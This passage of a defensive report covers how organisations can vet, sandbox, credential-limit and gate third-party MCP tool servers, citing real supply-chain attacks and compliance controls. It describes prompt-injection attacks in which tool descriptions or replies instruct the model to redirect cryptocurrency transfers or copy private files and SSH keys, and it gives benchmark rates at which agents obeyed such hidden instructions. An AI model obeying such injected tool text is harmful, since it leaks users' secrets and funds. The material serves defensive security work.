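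A second approver might have stopped the attack. GitHub can require another person to approve a change before it reaches the main branch, so the attacker would have needed to deceive or compromise two people. But few tool servers have a second person to do this. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 84% of server packages with a known maintainer count listed only one maintainer or publisher. This figure counts accounts named on the package, so some projects may have other contributors who could review changes.

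A solo maintainer can still add a separate approval step. With npm's staged publishing, a release waits until the maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. An attacker who controlled only the maintainer's laptop might not have had the phone. The step also has to be outside the attacker's control. The rewritten workflow suggests that publishing `dforge-mcp` originally required a manual action, which the attacker could remove by editing a file. Since version 11.5, pnpm has ranked staged releases above ordinary ones. If the project had used staging before, pnpm could have refused an unstaged 0.2.21 under its policy.

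The simplest protection for users would have been a delay before accepting new releases. Even one day would have kept out the malicious version. Santos-Grueiro tested the same measure on 41 malicious releases from 12 earlier attacks that used stolen credentials. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. However, the broken 0.2.20 release may have alerted somebody to the `dforge-mcp` attack, and a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for longer.

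CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes what triggers a release workflow. The maintainer would have had only 14 minutes to respond before the workflow could publish, and a volunteer might have been asleep. Blocking such changes until somebody approves them would be safer. A user's client might also have detected this change. If earlier releases came from tags, the certificate for 0.2.21 would have listed the main branch instead, and Santos-Grueiro's suggested comparison would have raised an alert, but it would have found no difference if the project had always released from the main branch.

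Removing the release did not clean the computers that had already run it. By September 20, neither OSV nor GitHub's advisory database had an entry for the attack, so a tool that relied on them would have given no warning. A lock file could have kept 0.2.21 in use after its removal from npm. CloudSEK advises users to pin version 0.2.22 and to treat any lock file that contains 0.2.21 as a sign of compromise.

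A much larger attack began in August 2026, when an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a popular caching library. The poisoned releases again had valid provenance, and the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. Trusted publishing makes a stolen npm token less useful, which gives attackers more reason to target GitHub accounts and developers' laptops. CloudSEK linked the malware in `dforge-mcp` to a campaign called PolinRider, and OpenSourceMalware found that 93.5% of that campaign's victims were individual developers. Individual developers are less likely than company staff to have a security team watching their machines.

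Provenance was still useful after the attack on `dforge-mcp`. Sigstore's public log retains the attacker's commit, so investigators could see which source code had produced the malicious package.

### Component lists in practice

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when an organisation already knows which component is dangerous. In September 2025, attackers compromised several widely used npm packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found that the official MCP software development kit for JavaScript and TypeScript depended on them indirectly. Any server built with the kit could therefore have been at risk, even if its author had never heard of the compromised packages. An organisation with accurate SBOMs for its 40 servers could have searched those SBOMs for the bad versions in minutes.

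An SBOM has to match the software that is running. If `npx` or `uvx` fetches newer dependencies at launch, an SBOM from the original review will be out of date. A signature shows who produced the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have left something out. An organisation can instead generate its own SBOM from a complete lock file.

An SBOM for an AI application may also omit the tool servers the application connects to. Majeed and colleagues point out that there is no vulnerability database specifically for MCP servers. General databases cover some servers that are npm or PyPI packages, including `postmark-mcp`. A hosted server may have no public package to look up, so the organisation would have to record its address and operator separately.

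### Signing tool definitions and reviews

For a local server, provenance also covers any tool definitions stored in the package. But the server can instead assemble its definitions while running or download them from elsewhere. A maintainer or reviewer could address this by signing a hash of the approved definitions, which clients would check against the definitions they receive at each connection.

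If the maintainer's release workflow signs the hash automatically, an attacker like the one behind `dforge-mcp` could use it to sign poisoned definitions too. A reviewer's signature would be harder for an attacker to obtain, but the reviewer would have to approve every legitimate change before users could accept it.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a related check that works with the existing protocol. A hosted server would publish a small signed file at a fixed web address, listing its identity, its version and the most sensitive kind of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the client would confirm that the signature comes from a key the organisation trusts and that the key's owner may approve servers for that kind of data. A hospital's client could then refuse to send patient records to a server approved only for public information.

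Relying on the signed file would be better than trusting a server's description of itself. But the file contains neither the tool definitions nor a hash of the server's code, so the definitions or the code could change while the file remains valid. Metere's system also lists the tools each server may offer, but it cannot prevent a malicious server from misusing a permitted tool. The system cannot yet withdraw an individual approval before the signer's key expires.

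Metere works for Enclawed, which includes the system in its own products. Adoption elsewhere is a bigger obstacle. Metere designed it to connect Enclawed's agent to Google's Gmail server. Google does not publish the signed file, so the agent relies on a local approval and a list of permitted tools instead.

Signed reviews could spare organisations more work than any of these checks. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes repositories of certified software modules, with provenance and signatures to show that users receive the code that was certified. A useful certificate for the ticket server would include hashes of the package, lock file and tool definitions, along with the date, the checks performed and any problems found. The EU's planned voluntary attestation programmes could eventually pay for such reviews.

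The certificate also needs to identify the review method. In the VIPER-MCP study, Cisco's scanner missed 95 vulnerable servers. Cisco could have signed a clean result for each of them, and every signature would have been valid. A review with its limits written down is more useful to a buyer than a badge marked only "passed".

### Hosted servers

The volunteer could publish provenance for the ticket server and then host a different version. Users who install the package can compare its hash with the signed one, but users who connect to a web address can't, because they never receive the package. The website's security certificate shows only who controls the address.

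Some AMD and Intel processors can provide stronger evidence by isolating a virtual machine and signing a report on the software it started with. *Kettle* (2026) uses this feature to attest builds. As the machine starts, it adds a hash of each component to a single measurement. The processor signs this measurement together with a hash of the build's provenance and a number chosen by whoever requested the build. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one.

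A hosted ticket server could use the same hardware to attest the code it is running. The client would send a new random number, check the signature on the report and compare the measurement with that of a reviewed version. The client would also need proof that its encrypted connection ended inside the measured machine. Otherwise, the operator could obtain a report from a machine running the reviewed code and send the user's access token to another machine.

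The measurement covers what the machine loaded when it started, so the reviewed software would also have to be unable to download and run new code later. The report also doesn't cover any outside service that receives data from the server. Every update would change the measurement, so the client would need a newly approved value each time. Renting suitable machines and maintaining all of this is a lot to ask of a volunteer who runs a free ticket server. If the code is public, an organisation may find it easier to run the server itself and check the package before starting it.

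## Limiting what a server can do

An organisation can assume that the volunteer's ticket server is malicious, or will be after its next update, and ask how much damage it could do. That depends on which files, network addresses and credentials the server can reach. The organisation controls this access, so it can limit the damage without a reply from the maintainer.

### Containers and sandboxes

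A local server normally runs with all the permissions of the user who starts it, and approving a tool call in the client does not reduce them. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Git server, whose `git_add` tool, which prepares files for a commit, used to accept files outside the project. An attacker who could influence the model, perhaps through a web page, could have made it add the user's SSH key (a login credential kept in a file) and then display the changes, including the key. The user would have seen two ordinary Git operations.

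A sandbox prevents this by keeping the key out of the server's reach. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine that can write only to named folders, contact only named addresses and use only limited memory and disk space. The server should inherit no credentials from the host.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) limits a server's access with a system modelled on Android's app permissions. A manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, and a Docker container enforces the manifest. The container installs the package, looks up the permitted hosts and then blocks all other outgoing traffic. The server needs no changes.

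One test of AgentBound used a server written to steal an SSH key. When only the network was blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere. When file access was also restricted, it could not read the key. Another test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the nine attacks that tried to use a file, command or address outside the manifest. The others stayed within the permitted limits or targeted only the model. The sandbox delayed a server's start by at most about 0.4 seconds and each operation by less than a millisecond.

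This design leaves a gap because the package can still use the network while it installs. Building the container image beforehand from a reviewed copy of the package would close that gap.

Deciding what each server should be allowed to do is harder. An AI pipeline drafted manifests for 296 popular servers, and the researchers sent 96 of them to the maintainers for review. About three quarters did not reply, so the paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% seems to be based on 21 clear answers, 17 of them favourable. Better evidence comes from a comparison with 48 manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand. The two versions agreed on 96.4% of individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely, so a person should check each draft. Writing a manifest by hand took about 20 minutes, so 40 servers would take about 13 hours. Somebody would still have to fill in the exact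 folders and addresses.

A sandbox that is too strict can break a legitimate server. Aun and colleagues made 780 calls to unmodified servers under their own isolation system, and all succeeded. But the Git server could not start under the strictest setting, because Git needs write access to `/dev/null`, a harmless system file that discards anything written to it. A tool that fetches web pages needed its destination declared for every call. A short list of permitted addresses suits a ticket server much better than a server that must be able to open any web page.

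Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 file-access flaws that their sandbox contained while normal use still worked. They counted a flaw only if the sandbox contained it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the sandbox succeeds.

Containers also fail if somebody configures them carelessly. *MCP-38* warns against giving a server access to Docker's control socket, since the server could then start a second container with access to the whole machine. A server that can write to a shared folder could leave a script there for somebody to run later. A container on the user's laptop cannot restrict a server hosted elsewhere.

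### Narrow credentials

A server in a perfect sandbox can still delete every ticket if its token allows deletion. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends short-lived tokens that allow only specific actions. For the ticket server, the organisation could create a separate tracker account with a token that allows nothing except creating tickets in one project. A stolen token would work only until it expires. The tracker would also log the server's actions under that account instead of an employee's, which makes odd behaviour easier to trace.

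This works only if the tracker offers such tokens, and some services give every token all of the user's rights. MCP supports OAuth 2.1, a standard way to grant access, but *AIP* (2026) points out that the holder of an OAuth token cannot reduce its rights before passing it on, so the organisation has to get a token with fewer rights from the tracker.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. On a hosted server with several users, a junior employee's request could then run with an administrator's rights. Such a mix-up does much less harm if nobody ever gives the server an administrator's token.

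### Gateways

A gateway can hide every tool except `create_ticket`, refuse calls with forbidden inputs and record the calls it allows. These controls protect against a model that picks the wrong tool, and against a server that adds a new tool after its approval. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* also suggests filters that remove personal data and secrets from messages. Many clients already have some of these controls. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of the applications they studied let users switch servers or tools off, and 90.8% kept some record of activity. A gateway applies the same rules to every client that connects through it.

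*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on how they present tools to the model, not on how well they block forbidden calls. Four of the gateways give the model every tool definition at once, while the other three show it definitions only after it searches for tools. The researchers hid malicious instructions in tools or in the data the agent worked with, and counted how often the agent carried them out.

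| Model | How the gateway presents tools | Ordinary tasks completed | Hidden attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | All at once | 75.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Through search | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | All at once | 87.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Through search | 85.1% | 30.9% |

With GPT-5.1, one gateway allowed only 11.3% of attacks, but this was partly because its agent failed at most tasks, including the attacker's. It completed just 23.3% of ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.4, search reduced successful attacks by about a third with almost no downside. Newer models may do better, but an attack success rate of about 30% is still a serious problem.

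Nearly all of the improvement was against attacks hidden in tools. When the attack was hidden in data, such as a customer record, the two designs did about equally well. Both kinds of gateway control which tools the model sees, but they pass on whatever those tools return.

Rules about destinations have a similar weakness. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a policy on 22 constructed actions. It allowed all 14 legitimate ones and blocked all six prohibited ones, but missed two designed to exploit its gaps. One was a request carrying a made-up line of sensitive text to a permitted address, which got through because the rule checked only the destination and not the contents.

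A gateway also inspects only the messages that pass through it, so it would have missed what the MIOU malware did in the background. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the two cryptocurrency exchanges' addresses would probably have stopped the server from downloading its payload.

### Allowlists that the client enforces

An allowlist in the client stops employees from bypassing the sandbox and the gateway by adding the same server directly. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes one for its Copilot assistant. The list applies in the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line tool and the VS Code editor. If the policy file contains an error, the client blocks servers instead of allowing them.

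Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets anyone connect any server by default. An administrator can deploy a fixed set of servers that replaces the user's own, or use an allowlist to filter the ones users add. Unless the administrator also turns on a separate setting, Claude Code merges that allowlist with the user's, so an employee can approve a server by editing a personal settings file.

Both products can match a server by its web address, its exact command or its name. Matching by name offers no protection, since users choose the names and could call any server `github`. Matching by command is safer, but an example in Anthropic's documentation, `npx -y server`, has no version number. An entry should pin a version or, better, a container image identified by its hash.

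Requiring an exact command still leaves a smaller gap, because Claude Code's filter ignores environment variables, some of which change what Node loads when it starts. An administrator can close the gap by deploying the complete server entry, including the variables, as part of the fixed set.

An organisation that permits three clients has to maintain three lists, and should block any client that has no such setting.

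### What these limits cannot stop

A server with permission to send email can misuse that permission. `postmark-mcp` added an extra recipient to the emails it sent. A strict sandbox would not have stopped this, because the server needed access to Postmark's service and the copies went through that same service. A gateway would have recorded an ordinary call, because the server added the recipient after receiving the call. A rule at the email service that allowed only certain recipients might have helped.

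A server can also do harm through the model without accessing anything itself. One server in the AgentBound tests only provided the time, but its tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The model would have made those transfers with a different, legitimate tool, so the sandbox around the time server could not have blocked them.

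The ticket server could do the same thing in its replies. After creating a ticket, it could return the ticket number along with an instruction to read a private file and paste it into the next ticket. For a tool this simple, a gateway could reject any reply that is not a ticket number. If replies must contain free text, the organisation can restrict what else the model can do in the same session. An assistant that files tickets probably doesn't need access to private files or a tool for sending email.

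### From request to removal

Suppose a support employee wants an assistant to use the volunteer's server to turn customers' emails into tickets. The security team adds the request to its inventory. It notes who asked and who will use the server, as Boyens and colleagues recommend.

The team then rates the server's risk by what it could access. With an employee's normal token, it could read every customer's name and every unfixed fault, and delete the tickets afterwards, so the rating is high. But the task only requires creating tickets in one project. With a token limited to that, a malicious server could still leak the text of new tickets or fill the project with false ones. The team lowers the rating to moderate, but no lower, because the emails contain personal data and an attacker could send an email.

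There are four possible answers to the request:

- **The ticketing company's own server** would be the best choice, because that company already holds the data, but in this example it has not built one.
- **An internal fork** makes sense if the team needs to change the code or expects the volunteer to stop maintaining it.
- **A frozen, sandboxed copy** suits a server that already works and needs little access.
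- **Refusal** is right if the tracker offers only all-powerful tokens, if the server exists only as a stranger's hosted service, or if the review finds behaviour that nobody can explain.

The team chooses the frozen copy. A reviewer reads the code and the tool definitions, then runs the server in a sandbox with a test account on the tracker and watches which addresses it contacts. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of pre-adoption audit, but recommends a separate sandbox, such as Docker, when the tool runs an ordinary server that is not yet trusted. A clean test cannot rule out malware that stays inactive for a week, so the team keeps the limits in place after approval.

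The approval record is short:

- **Software:** one container image, with hashes of the image, the lock file and the tool definitions
- **Files:** none from the user's computer
- **Network:** the tracker's address only
- **Token:** can create tickets in one project, expires after 90 days
- **Tools:** `create_ticket` only
- **Owner:** a named support engineer, with a deputy

The owner approves updates, renews the token and responds to alerts. If nobody on the support team wants this job, the security team should refuse the request, because the server would soon be running without anyone looking after it.

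The approval lapses if any of the recorded details change. The team also reviews the server if it tries to contact a blocked address, if somebody reports a flaw in it or its dependencies, if its repository is archived or changes hands, or if another department wants to use it with different data. The sandbox catches some changes by itself, because an update that needs a new address can't connect to it until somebody permits the connection. The team also reviews the server once a year to catch anything the other triggers miss.

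Eight months later, the ticketing company releases its own server. The owner first revokes the token used by the volunteer's server, which also disables any copies the team does not know about. The owner then removes the server from the gateway and the allowlists, deletes the image and closes the inventory entry, but keeps the logs. Users need a message about the change, because a client may drop the server without explaining why.

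### Which controls this evidence meets

The NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(7) Code Execution In Protected Environments* fits this approach closely. It allows executable code from sources with "limited or no warranty" to run only in a confined physical or virtual machine environment, and only after explicit approval. The ticket server's MIT licence offers no warranty, so the control plausibly covers it. A strict assessor might insist on a full virtual machine, since a container shares the core of the host's operating system.

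CM-7(8) is stricter and prohibits such code except for compelling mission or operational requirements, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-7(8) Binary Or Machine Executable Code*. An organisation that has adopted it would struggle to justify an exception for an assistant that only reduces the support team's typing.

| Controls | Evidence for the frozen copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 5.9; NIST CM-8 | Inventory entry with version, components and owner | Met |
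| ISO 8.19; NIST CM-7(5), CM-11 | Approval record and enforced allowlists | Met |
| NIST RA-9 | Rating based on data and actions | Met |
| NIST CM-7(7) | Approval and sandbox | Met, if the assessor accepts a container |
| ISO 5.19, 5.21; NIST SR-3, SR-6 | Review of code and dependencies, with no answers from the maintainer | Partly met |
| ISO 5.22 | The organisation's own logs and checks, with no reports from the maintainer | Partly met |
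| ISO 5.20; NIST SA-4 | No agreed terms | Not met |
| NIST SR-8 | No promise to report incidents | Not met |
| NIST SA-9 | Not needed for a local copy; no exit terms for a volunteer's hosted server | Not met if hosted |

The unmet controls all depend on a commitment from another party. Boyens and colleagues call SR-8 "Notification Agreements", and sandboxing cannot produce an agreement. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risk, links SA-4, SA-9 and SR-6 to contract terms, although the organisation can cover much of SR-6 through its own research.

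An organisation may pass an audit despite an unmet control, because both standards leave room to adapt. It can record that no supplier exists, explain how the sandbox and the narrow token reduce the risk, and name the manager who accepted the remaining risk. An auditor may still object if the server handles very sensitive data.

### Who bears the cost

The obvious objection is that the organisation using the server has to do all this work. A commercial supplier would answer the questionnaire, fix flaws in its own product and spread the cost over its customers. With a community-maintained server, the organisation writes the manifest, runs the gateway and pays an engineer to look after free software.

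The organisation using the server already carried the risk. Under the MIT licence, the volunteer would not have paid for a leak caused by an honest mistake, with or without a sandbox. Sandboxing replaces an uncertain and possibly large loss with a smaller, more predictable expense.

This is a good answer to who is responsible, but it doesn't help a company whose only security engineer has no time. Client makers could do more of the work once for everyone. Huang and colleagues propose that each tool definition list the files the tool needs, so that a client could show the list to the user and enforce it. A malicious server could still ask for too much, but the user would at least see the request. Until clients offer something like this, a small company can limit the work by approving fewer servers and refusing those that need broad access.
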